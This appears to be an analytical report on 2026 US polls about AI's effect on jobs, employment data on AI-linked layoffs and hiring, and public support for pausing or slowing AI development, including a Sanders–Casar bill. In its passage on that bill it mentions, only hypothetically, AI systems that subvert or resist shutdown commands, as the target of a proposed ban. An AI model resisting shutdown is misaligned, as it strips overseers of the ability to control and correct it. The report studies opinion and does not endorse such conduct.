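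**Age.** Poll results differ on young adults' expectations. Young adults were the most likely age group to expect fewer job opportunities in Quinnipiac's survey but the least likely in the CBS poll, at 57% of those under 30 compared with 70% of those aged 45 to 64. In Gallup's survey, 75% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, compared with 79% nationally and 84% of those aged 45 to 59. Pew found almost no difference among age groups under 65.

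The CBS result is probably the least reliable of the four, because opt-in samples can give very inaccurate results for young people. Roser cites an extreme example in which 20% of Americans under 30 in an opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its probability panel the same question, 3% agreed. Even without the CBS poll, though, only Quinnipiac's poll supports the claim that young people are the most pessimistic.

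The probability polls agree much more closely on how opinion has changed. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose 13 points in one year in Gallup's survey and 12 points over two years in Pew's. The share of Gallup's youngest group expecting AI to increase jobs fell from 14% in 2025 to 5% in 2026.

Although 81% of Gen Z expected fewer opportunities, only 26% of those with jobs were concerned about their own. Many people that age have jobs they don't plan to keep, and they may be worried about the careers they hope to enter. In May, YouGov asked about jobs that people and their families rely on, and 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried, more than in older groups. That question also covered students and the jobs of parents or partners.

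**Income.** In YouGov's May poll, 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried about jobs they rely on, compared with 47% of people with higher incomes. Quinnipiac found no steady pattern by income, except that households above $200,000 were less worried on both questions.

People with degrees were slightly more likely to predict national job losses. The gap was 5 points in Quinnipiac's survey and 7 points among white respondents in the CBS poll (73% with a degree, 66% without), both too small to support a firm conclusion. The education gap in workers' fear for their own jobs may have changed more. Marketplace reported that, up to 2022, workers without college degrees had been the most anxious about technology for as long as Gallup had asked. In Quinnipiac's 2026 survey, workers with and without degrees were equally concerned.

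In the Quinnipiac survey, white-collar workers were more likely than blue-collar workers to use AI in their jobs (49% to 18%) and to fear for those jobs (32% to 22%). Makridis (2026), in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, found that frequent users were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear losing their jobs within five years. This may be because frequent users have seen what AI can do, or because the jobs where it is most useful are the most vulnerable. Makridis also found that well-structured management practices removed the link between using AI and anxiety, which suggests that exposure to AI alone does not explain the anxiety.

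**Party.** Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to expect fewer opportunities in Quinnipiac's survey and 18 points more likely to expect fewer jobs in the CBS poll (74% to 56%). These are among the clearest group differences in any of the polls. Majorities of Republicans in both polls still expected losses. Quinnipiac found almost no party gap in workers' concern about their own jobs (24% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans). Having a Republican president who favours the AI industry may affect what people predict for the country but have little influence on what they expect at their own workplace.

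### Whether Americans are souring on AI in general

News stories often treat pessimism about jobs as part of a broader turn against AI. Americans were more negative than positive about AI in 2026. Roser compared five probability surveys with different questions and found this in every one. The imbalance was particularly large among people with strong views. In the ABC News poll, for example, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

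It is less clear whether attitudes are getting worse. According to McClain and Park, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021, when Pew first asked, to 52% in 2023, and has barely changed since. The share more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 10% between 2021 and 2023 and was 9% in 2026.

Americans' views of AI worsened from 2025 to 2026 in other polls. In Gallup's survey, the share of respondents who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. In Quinnipiac's, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% to 55%.

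Gallup's 2026 increase returned its figure to about its 2023 level of 40%, after two years of milder views. Pew's national result was also almost the same in 2026 as in 2023, and both polls found a large rise among young adults.

| Year | Pew, all adults: more concerned than excited | Pew, ages 18–29 | Pew, ages 50–64 | Gallup, all adults: more harm than good | Gallup, ages 18–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
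| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% | 40% | 30% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% | 31% | 36% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% | 39% | 47% |

Opposite shifts among younger and older adults kept Pew's total flat, and Gallup's survey must have had similar shifts. Adults under 30 are about a fifth of all adults, so a 17-point rise among them would by itself raise Gallup's total by more than 3 points. The total fell by 1 point, so the figure for adults 30 and over must have dropped by 5 or 6 points, from about 42% to 37%.

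The polls still differ on the change from 2025 to 2026. Gallup's total rose by 8 points, and Pew's rose by 2, which is within the margin of error. Gallup found more negative views in every age group, but Pew found that concern fell by 5 points among people aged 50 to 64.

The difference in wording is a plausible explanation. Pew asks how people feel about AI, while Gallup and Quinnipiac ask them to judge its effects. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 might decide only in 2026 that AI does more harm than good. That change would raise Gallup's and Quinnipiac's figures but not Pew's, because the person would already have been giving Pew's most negative answer.

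Some of the increase also came from people who previously had no opinion. Between Quinnipiac's two surveys, the share expecting more harm rose by 11 points, while the share with no opinion fell by 7, from 18% to 11%. The share expecting more good fell by only 4 points, from 38% to 34%, so few supporters of AI appear to have changed sides.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that broad views of AI were stable in 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares about 1,300 adults surveyed in February and March with a similar number surveyed in June and July, so it would have missed any change before February. Quinnipiac's results were also stable over a similar period. In its second release, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share expecting more harm was 53% in September, only 2 points below March. Most of the souring Quinnipiac found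 therefore took place between April 2025 and March 2026, well before the September warnings from AI company staff and the October walkout.

Those warnings may have changed opinion about AI's dangers more than about its effect on daily life. People can come to see AI as a serious danger to humanity without expecting it to make their daily lives worse. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September 18–21 poll in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

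## What employment figures showed in 2026

Through November 2026, US employment figures showed weak hiring, particularly of young people in office jobs, but no general loss of jobs to AI. Economists disagreed about how much of the weak hiring AI had caused.

### The job market in late 2026

Unemployment was 4.0% in November, which is low by US standards. Payrolls shrank by 6,000, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and government statisticians lowered their payroll figures for September and October by a combined 78,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). A loss of 6,000 out of roughly 160 million jobs is too small to distinguish from no change. Earlier in the year, monthly results ranged from a loss of 156,000 in February to a gain of 214,000 in March (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*).

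The unemployment rate can fall even when nobody finds a job. It is the share of the labour force without work, and the labour force includes only people who have a job or are looking for one. If 41 people in a labour force of 1,000 are unemployed, the rate is 4.1%. If one of them gives up looking, it falls to 40/999, or 4.0%. In November the US labour force shrank by about 178,000, or roughly one person in a thousand, and the rate fell by a tenth of a point. Some of the people who left probably retired, while others may have given up looking. Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics still called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want to work already have jobs.

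November's job losses are hard to blame on AI. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transportation and warehousing 13,000 and government 12,000. Manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by investment in AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* pointed instead to high interest rates and inflation.

But a modest effect is hard to detect in national totals. Goldman Sachs economists estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in the industries it affects by about 11,000 jobs a month, a loss too small to see among monthly swings of 100,000 or more.

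### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

A more direct method is to count the layoffs that employers blame on AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, and in total about one job in 770. The count includes only layoffs that companies announced and chose to attribute to AI.

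Companies have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. An executive who hired too many people during the pandemic may prefer to describe layoffs as a move towards new technology, which also tends to please investors. *AI & Jobs*, a review of 28 studies published by the advocacy group TechEquity, claims that this explains many of the layoffs attributed to AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies and so has an interest in AI's reputation, has made a similar argument, saying that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs that companies were cutting.

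In other cases, companies cut jobs to pay for AI, without AI taking over the work. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes a monthly count of announced job cuts, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, the money for those jobs was going to AI. A company that lays off 500 people to pay for computer chips can truthfully cite AI as the reason, but those layoffs are little evidence that software can replace workers.

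The count also leaves out jobs that companies never advertise, hiring freezes, and teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave. Goldman's modelled loss of 11,000 jobs a month is more than twice the monthly average of layoffs attributed to AI, which suggests that most of the loss happens without an announcement.

In the poll of employed adults mentioned earlier, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Across the US workforce, that would be nearly 5 million people, more than 20 times Goldman's count. Part of the difference is that small firms rarely announce layoffs, but some workers must also be guessing why their employer cut their job.

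The monthly figures are erratic too. By Challenger's count, employers cited AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, and for only 1,265 in October, the fewest in any month of the year to that point. A few large announcements can dominate a month, and employers may also have grown warier of naming AI as the public turned against it, so neither figure is a good guide to the underlying trend.

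Dong and Briggs also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres had risen 319,000 above the broader construction trend since 2022, up from 212,000 in the estimate Fortune reported in June. Subtracting the 208,000 job cuts from this figure would not give AI's net effect on employment, because the 208,000 is a tally of announced cuts, while the 319,000 is an estimated departure from a trend, and the two start in different years. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off graphic designers can retrain quickly as electricians.

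### The missing white-collar jobs

If companies respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer people, the effect should appear as jobs that were never created. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US estimated in November that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if pre-pandemic growth had continued. The researchers wrote of the missing workers, "They're not being hired in the first place" (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

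The researchers took the path of white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019, extended it to 2026, and compared the result with the actual number of jobs:

33.4 million projected − 31.9 million actual = 1.5 million missing

White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. That fall explains less than half of the gap between white-collar employment and its old trend. The rest of the "missing" jobs are ones that employers never created.

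This method relies heavily on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The gap is 4.5% of the projected total and built up over about seven years, so slowing growth by just two-thirds of a percentage point a year would produce it. Many things could do that, including higher interest rates and the reversal of a pandemic hiring boom, both of which the researchers mention. The shrinking labour force is another possible cause, since employers cannot fill jobs without applicants. The subtraction gives the same 1.5 million whatever the cause, so it cannot show that AI is responsible.

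Comparing industries is somewhat more informative, because high interest rates and a shortage of workers also affect firms that use little AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries where AI use is widespread, but hardly changed across the wider economy. The decline is small, though. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20% of an industry's postings, a fall of 5% would take them to 19%. The industries that use the most AI, such as software, also hired unusually heavily in 2021 and 2022, which makes later years look worse.

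RAISE US launched in June with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). A group that funds retraining has some reason to emphasise disruption, although companies that sell AI might prefer that it did not.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

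*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), by three Stanford economists, provides the most detailed evidence that AI is reducing employment. It uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of US workers through June 2026. The study found no sign of job losses across the economy as a whole. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

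An occupation is "exposed" if AI could do many of its tasks. Researchers typically divide each job into tasks and ask people or an AI model which ones AI could do. TechEquity objects that these judges often do not know the work, and that employers may keep a worker even when AI can do much of the job. The second objection matters less for the Stanford study than for a forecast, because the study measures employment changes in exposed occupations instead of assuming that exposed workers will lose their jobs.

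The 19% figure compares employment of young workers in exposed occupations with that in less exposed ones, and is not the share of young workers who lost a job. If employment of young workers had grown by 10% in the less exposed occupations, a 19% gap would mean that it had fallen by about 11% in the exposed ones (1.10 × 0.81 ≈ 0.89). Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, and little from dismissals.

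Several other findings in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* are consistent with an effect of AI. Employment fell mainly where people use AI to replace human tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it to assist with them. The gap remained when the economists excluded technology firms and adjusted for remote work and for how strongly occupations react to interest rates.

The study also has weaknesses, most of which Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. The gap shrinks after an adjustment for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence began before generative AI existed. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, adds that the results depend more on the choice of statistical model once the economists account for each firm's overall hiring. This matters because a firm that stops recruiting for any reason will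 soon have fewer 23-year-olds. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

The strongest reply to the claim that AI is keeping young people out of work is a September paper by two economists at the University of California, Los Angeles, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026). If the claim were true, unemployment among new graduates should have risen in the summer of 2026, when the first class to graduate into widespread workplace AI was looking for jobs. Fairlie and Wu found no such rise in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey.

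They compared graduates aged 22 to 25 with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. If G is the unemployment rate of recent graduates and C is the rate of a comparison group, the estimate is

(G in 2026 − G in earlier years) − (C in 2026 − C in earlier years)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown. The remaining difference was not statistically significant. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, which avoids the problem with the official rate described above. This raised the unemployment rate among recent graduates by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

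The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the previous four years, but according to 冷眸 the Stanford gap had already reached about 15% by July 2025. If AI was reducing graduate hiring in those earlier years, the comparison would miss much of the effect. Recent graduates are also a small group in any household survey, so a moderate rise in their unemployment could go undetected.

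The studies disagree about the cause of young workers' difficulties. Axios reported that unemployment among graduates under 29 was 3.1% before the pandemic and has been 3.7% since 2022. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence linking graduate unemployment in 2026 to occupations that allow remote work. Beginners are harder to train remotely, and remote work spread shortly before generative AI did, often in the same office jobs. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising too early for AI to be the cause, and later moved with the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The Stanford economists adjusted for remote work and interest rates and still found a gap. Their case would be stronger if junior vacancies had fallen more steeply than senior ones, but one study of job postings described in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026)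 found no significantly steeper decline.

AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, such as customer service and software development. The size of the effect is uncertain and could be much smaller than 19%.

### Whether the public's expectations were well founded

Americans probably overestimate how many jobs AI has already taken. As the previous section noted, more than a quarter of young adults said that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. If the 208,000 layoffs in Goldman's figure were the only jobs lost to AI, a person would need to know the work histories of about 240 randomly chosen workers to have roughly a one-in-four chance of knowing someone who had lost one. Unannounced losses narrow the gap between the survey and the layoff figure, but probably don't close it.

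Pew's question covers the next 20 years, so current job losses are not enough to answer it. Only 25% of US workplaces were using AI by late 2026, according to the government survey that Goldman cites. Employment data also reflect the effects of tools companies had already adopted, and later tools will be more capable.

Forecasters disagree about where this leads. Goldman's Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace one in 11 workers, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published two days after the walkout. The consultancy McKinsey expects about 11 million US workers, roughly one in 15, to need new occupations within a decade. But it also forecasts, in *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), that the economy could create more jobs over that period than automation replaces. If so, the majority in Pew's survey would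 be right that AI will take people's jobs but wrong about the total number of jobs.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he expected AI to displace more workers by now than it has. Briggs says one reason for the delay is that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026) reports that Goldman expects the current market, with little hiring and little firing, to last another year. Until a recession comes, one would expect few layoffs whether AI can replace few workers or employers are waiting to use it.

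## Polls on slowing or pausing AI development

In September 2026, 68% of likely voters in one poll supported a bill that would pause advanced AI development. In another poll that month, which also offered slowing development as an option, only 30% of adults wanted it to stop. These results can both be right, because many people will accept a halt when it is the only option but would prefer something milder.

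### Whether AI is moving too fast

Questions about the speed of AI development require the least commitment from respondents because they mention no policy. In February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In an Economist/YouGov poll of May 9–11, 71% of respondents said "too fast", compared with 65% in another poll three weeks later. YouGov (2026) describes the two questions as similar, not identical. The 6-point difference is more likely to reflect the change in wording than a real shift in opinion over three weeks.

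The table adds two polls. The Democratic research firm Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people through online panels in March, and AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel in late September. The last column leaves out people who were unsure or did not answer.

| Survey dates, 2026 | Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
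|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 17–23 | Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| March 11 | Blue Rose Research | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% | 67% |
| May 29–June 1 | YouGov | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| September 24–28 | AP-NORC, from Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The share choosing "too fast" was almost the same in Pew's February survey and AP-NORC's September one, but "about right" was 8 points higher in the AP-NORC poll and "too slow" was 6 points higher. As with the polls about jobs, this is probably because nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three answers, while 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure.

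These polls do not show Americans becoming more worried about AI's speed during 2026. AP-NORC conducted its interviews after the September warnings from AI company staff and calls for a slowdown from leaders of some of the companies. Differences between pollsters may hide a smaller shift in opinion, but a large increase in worry would probably be visible.

BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* mentions a Politico poll in which 44% thought AI was developing too quickly. This figure is much lower than the other results, so on its own it deserves little weight.

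Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart on the pace of AI development. In YouGov's late May poll, 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's late September poll, Labow reported, the figures were 76% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans, a gap of 22 points, up from 5. Some Republicans may have followed President Trump, who had meanwhile opposed slowing AI development because he said China would gain an advantage. But the polls also worded their questions differently. AP-NORC asked about AI technology "in the U.S.", which could have made respondents think of foreign competition.

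The age patterns conflict too. Ortutay and Sanders found more concern among adults under 30 than among those 60 or older. In YouGov's poll, people under 45 were more likely than older people to think the pace was about right (28% versus 18%), although a majority of every age group called it too fast.

People who think AI is moving too fast may not want it to stop. Some may want it to advance more slowly, so that schools and employers have time to adapt, and others may want nothing from the government. In Blue Rose's survey, 57% said AI was moving too fast, but 41% were pessimistic about its future development and 44% were optimistic. So at least 16% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast without being pessimistic about its future.

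Few Americans accept the most extreme argument for a ban, either. In YouGov's late May poll, 22% of adults agreed and 50% disagreed with a claim by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the poll did not name, that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. At least 43% therefore said AI was advancing too quickly but did not agree that superintelligence would kill everyone.

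### Accepting a slower pace

When pollsters ask Americans to choose between speed and safety in AI development, large majorities choose safety. Questions that state a tradeoff like this are a better test of what people want. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted faster progress even if it led to mistakes, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, 9% put speed first, and 11% were unsure.

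Gallup ran that survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works to strengthen US competitiveness in technology. The result is more convincing because a sponsor with that aim has no obvious interest in finding that the public would accept slower progress. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

The Harris poll's choice between "get it right" and "mistakes" favours the first option. In a December 2025 poll of registered voters, Fox News gave a more attractive reason for speed, staying ahead of countries like China. Even so, about two in ten chose rapid development and eight in ten chose a careful approach (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

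Competition with China seems to matter less to the public than to the president. In AP-NORC's September poll, slightly fewer than half of adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to prioritise competing with countries like China on AI, while about eight in ten thought the same of keeping AI under human control.

Support for slowing down is lower when people hear a good argument for speed and can decline to take a side. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* describes a January 2024 question that presented faster AI development as a way to better lives and a richer economy, and slower development as a response to safety risks. In the survey, 47% leaned towards slowing down, 24% towards speeding up and 29% towards neither. Among people who took a side, about two-thirds preferred to slow down. Because the survey is old, some of the difference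 from later polls may be a real change of opinion.

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In a separate Quinnipiac release, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails.

None of these proposals is a moratorium, because a company could meet the standards, follow the rules and keep building more powerful systems, though later than planned.

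### Yes-or-no questions about a pause

Polls proposing an actual pause already found majority support in 2025. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults conducted from July 30 to August 4, 2025. The question began "Some experts have proposed a temporary pause" and described a pause on AI systems "that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place".

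| Answer to Verasight's question | Share |
|---|---|
| Strongly favour | 36.1% |
| Somewhat favour | 30.6% |
| Not sure | 16.9% |
| Somewhat oppose | 11.3% |
| Strongly oppose | 5.0% |

In total, 67% were in favour and 16% against. Strong supporters outnumbered strong opponents by seven to one but made up only a little over a third of the public.

Verasight sponsored the poll itself and had no evident stake in the policy. It recruits its panel partly by random sampling of addresses and phone numbers and partly through online advertising, which places it between a probability panel and an opt-in sample. The question mentioned experts who want a pause but none who oppose one, which may have raised support somewhat. It also described systems that many respondents would have considered hypothetical in the summer of 2025, and it is easier to agree to halt a future technology than one you use at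 work.

Support was similar, at 64%, for the "immediate pause" in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll. Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the poll, interviewed 2,000 adults from September 29 to October 5 and reported a margin of error of 2.2 points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Verasight's margin was 3.1 points, which gives a margin of 3.8 points for comparing the two polls, so their results are statistically indistinguishable.

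The pollsters gave respondents short definitions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and asked about benefits, risks and policy. If the questionnaire followed the order of Bryson Gillette's report, respondents considered how AI might harm humanity before they answered questions on how to govern it.

Other answers in the same survey make the 64% harder to interpret. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. Since the two shares total 137%, at least 37% of respondents must have supported both that and an immediate pause. Taken literally, the two conflict, because development cannot continue slowly during a pause. These respondents may have wanted a pause first and regulation afterwards, or may have approved of anything that sounded like caution. In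 either case, the 64% measures how many people found a pause acceptable, and some of them may have preferred regulation.

Far fewer people wanted a permanent ban, with 17% saying that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI. Another 40% wanted a halt until developers could prove it safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, 64% gave one of these two answers. Only 5% wanted companies to develop either kind as quickly as possible.

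The pauses in these polls would also end at different points. Verasight's would end once regulation was stronger, which Congress could achieve by passing a law. The Future of Life Institute's would require proof of safety, which is much harder to meet. Researchers disagree about what would count as proof and may never find it, so the pause could last for decades. Support for the two pauses was about the same, which suggests that most respondents were reacting to the general idea and did not think much about when the pause would end.

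### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about the bill that Sanders and Casar had just announced. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the bill's permanent ban on superintelligence covers any system that surpasses human intelligence, could overthrow human governments, or has dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. The summary in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, is narrower, describing programs that can both surpass human cognition and resist attempts to turn them off.

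The pause on "advanced" AI would last until a new federal agency exists to regulate it and set safety rules. Sanders's office says the bill would hold companies to their own promises. It points out that Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause or delay new models if the technology got ahead of the company's safeguards.

Data for Progress surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters and found that 68% supported the proposal to pause advanced AI development temporarily and prohibit superintelligent programs permanently, while 25% opposed it. Majorities in every party group supported the bill.

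| Group | Support the bill |
|---|---|
| All likely voters | 68% |
| Democrats | 72% |
| Independents and third-party voters | 70% |
| Republicans | 63% |

The 9-point party gap is probably real but modest. If Democrats and Republicans each made up a third of the sample, or about 430 people, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 6 points. The gap is much smaller than the 22-point gap on AI's speed in the AP-NORC poll later that month, but the comparison is rough because the polls asked different questions and one surveyed likely voters while the other surveyed adults.

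Common Dreams does not quote the question or name a sponsor. It also does not say whether respondents knew that Sanders, a democratic socialist, had written the bill, or whether they heard any arguments against it. Both could matter a great deal, particularly among Republicans. The poll asked about the bill as a whole, so the 68% does not show how popular the pause or the permanent ban would be alone.

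The timing makes it unlikely that the September warnings explain the result. Sanders announced the bill on September 3, the same day OpenAI released its Astra model, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. Data for Progress released its results on September 9, the day after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the company and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Several other researchers then backed his warning. Unless the pollster saw the bill early, it did its interviews within six days, most or all of them before Coxon resigned. Common Dreams presented the poll and the warnings together, but the 68% mostly reflects opinion before the warnings.

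Support was about the same as in the previous year's Verasight poll (68% compared with 67%), but opposition was higher (25% compared with 16%). Among people who took a side, support was 73% in 2026 and 80% in 2025. The two polls do not show whether demand for a pause rose or fell, because the bill asks for more than Verasight's temporary pause did, and likely voters tend to have firmer opinions about politics than other adults.

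### A pause compared with milder measures

Support for a halt falls sharply when people can choose a less drastic policy. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels on June 10 and 11, 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points (AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026). On most of its policy questions, respondents had to choose between two positions, each presented with the strongest objection to it (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

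The web version of the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to an outright ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. In another question, they preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

About one in five voters or almost two in three therefore chose a ban, depending largely on the alternative they were offered. Some of the difference is because one ban was outright and the other temporary. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of them chose a ban over no regulation but not over safety standards.

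The AI Policy Institute wants mandatory standards, so this result helps its case, and it described the standards specifically enough to make them sound practical. But giving respondents the strongest objection to each option is fairer than asking about a pause without mentioning any objections. It also makes the questions harder to answer, and more than one in eight respondents chose neither side in each question.

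Quinnipiac University, which has no stake in the policy, found similar results in its September poll. It gave respondents four views of what AI companies in the United States should do and asked which was closest to their own. Slowing down was chosen by 47%, and 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". The remaining 23% chose another option or gave no answer.

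Even the 30% supported only a fairly limited halt. Evaluating a system's safety is much less demanding than proving that it is safe, and some respondents may have imagined a few months of testing. Fewer people might have supported a halt with the Future of Life Institute's condition.

Concern about AI was far more common in this poll than support for stopping it. 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned. So at least 8% were very concerned but did not want companies to stop. Since 86% supported independent safety standards, at least 56% wanted those standards but did not choose a halt.

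One reason may be the kind of danger people have in mind. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Someone who mainly fears people using AI to commit fraud or design weapons may see more use in controlling who has access to AI than in stopping research on more powerful systems.

A CBS News poll published on September 18, *Will AI harm humans?*, similarly found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. It also found optimism about scientific advances from AI alongside concern about jobs. People who hope for new medicines have a reason to want AI research to continue, even if more slowly.

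The table lists the polls that asked about a pause, a ban or a stop. Dates marked "published" show when the results were released, not when the interviews took place.

| Date | Poll | Population | Position of the pollster or sponsor | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 30–August 4, 2025 | Verasight | 1,509 adults | None evident | Temporary pause until regulation is stronger | 67% for, 16% against |
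| September 29–October 5, 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults | Favours a pause | "Immediate pause" until AI is proven safe | 64% for |
| June 10–11, 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Favours regulation | Ban on more powerful systems, or required safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| June 10–11, 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Favours regulation | Temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
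| Published September 9, 2026 | Data for Progress, from Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely voters | Progressive firm | Pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
| Published September 18, 2026 | CBS News | US adults | None evident | Slowing or stopping AI development | Slowing preferred to stopping |
| Published September 30, 2026 | Quinnipiac University | US adults | None evident | Four options on the pace of development | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

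There is little independent evidence from the autumn of 2026. Quinnipiac and CBS News had no stake in the policy, but both included stopping alongside slowing in their answer options. The figure of 68% support for the Sanders–Casar bill comes from a firm on the same side of politics as the bill's sponsors. All three polls appeared before the October 20 walkout, so they cannot reflect its effect on opinion.

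The results fit together better than they seem to. Suppose that everyone who chose "stop" in Quinnipiac's poll would also support the bill, along with a share s of those who chose "slow down", and nobody else. To reach 68%, s has to satisfy

30% + 47% × s = 68%

which gives s ≈ 0.81. About four in five people who would rather slow AI down would then have to say yes to a pause when nobody offers them a slowdown. The calculation is only an illustration, because one poll covered adults and the other likely voters. But it is plausible that most people who want AI to slow down would prefer a pause to leaving things as they are.

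Roughly two-thirds of Americans were willing to support a pause, but only about three in ten preferred one to slower development. A reporter can cite the first figure to say that most Americans support a pause on advanced AI, but these polls don't show that most want AI development to stop.

Leading Democrats were cautious even about the milder versions of Sanders's demand. In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible 2028 presidential candidates whether they supported his call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Only one answered directly, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). A large majority of voters would probably support that call in a poll. The candidates may have doubted that voters would still agree once opponents described the drawbacks of a halt, or that many would base their vote on it. They may also have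 worried about antagonising the AI industry.

### Whether fear for jobs drives support for a pause

The walkout's organisers used job losses as one of their arguments for a freeze. In the May 9–11 Economist/YouGov poll, 51% of adults were pessimistic about AI's effects on society and 25% were optimistic, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The poll also found that 51% were very or somewhat worried about household jobs.

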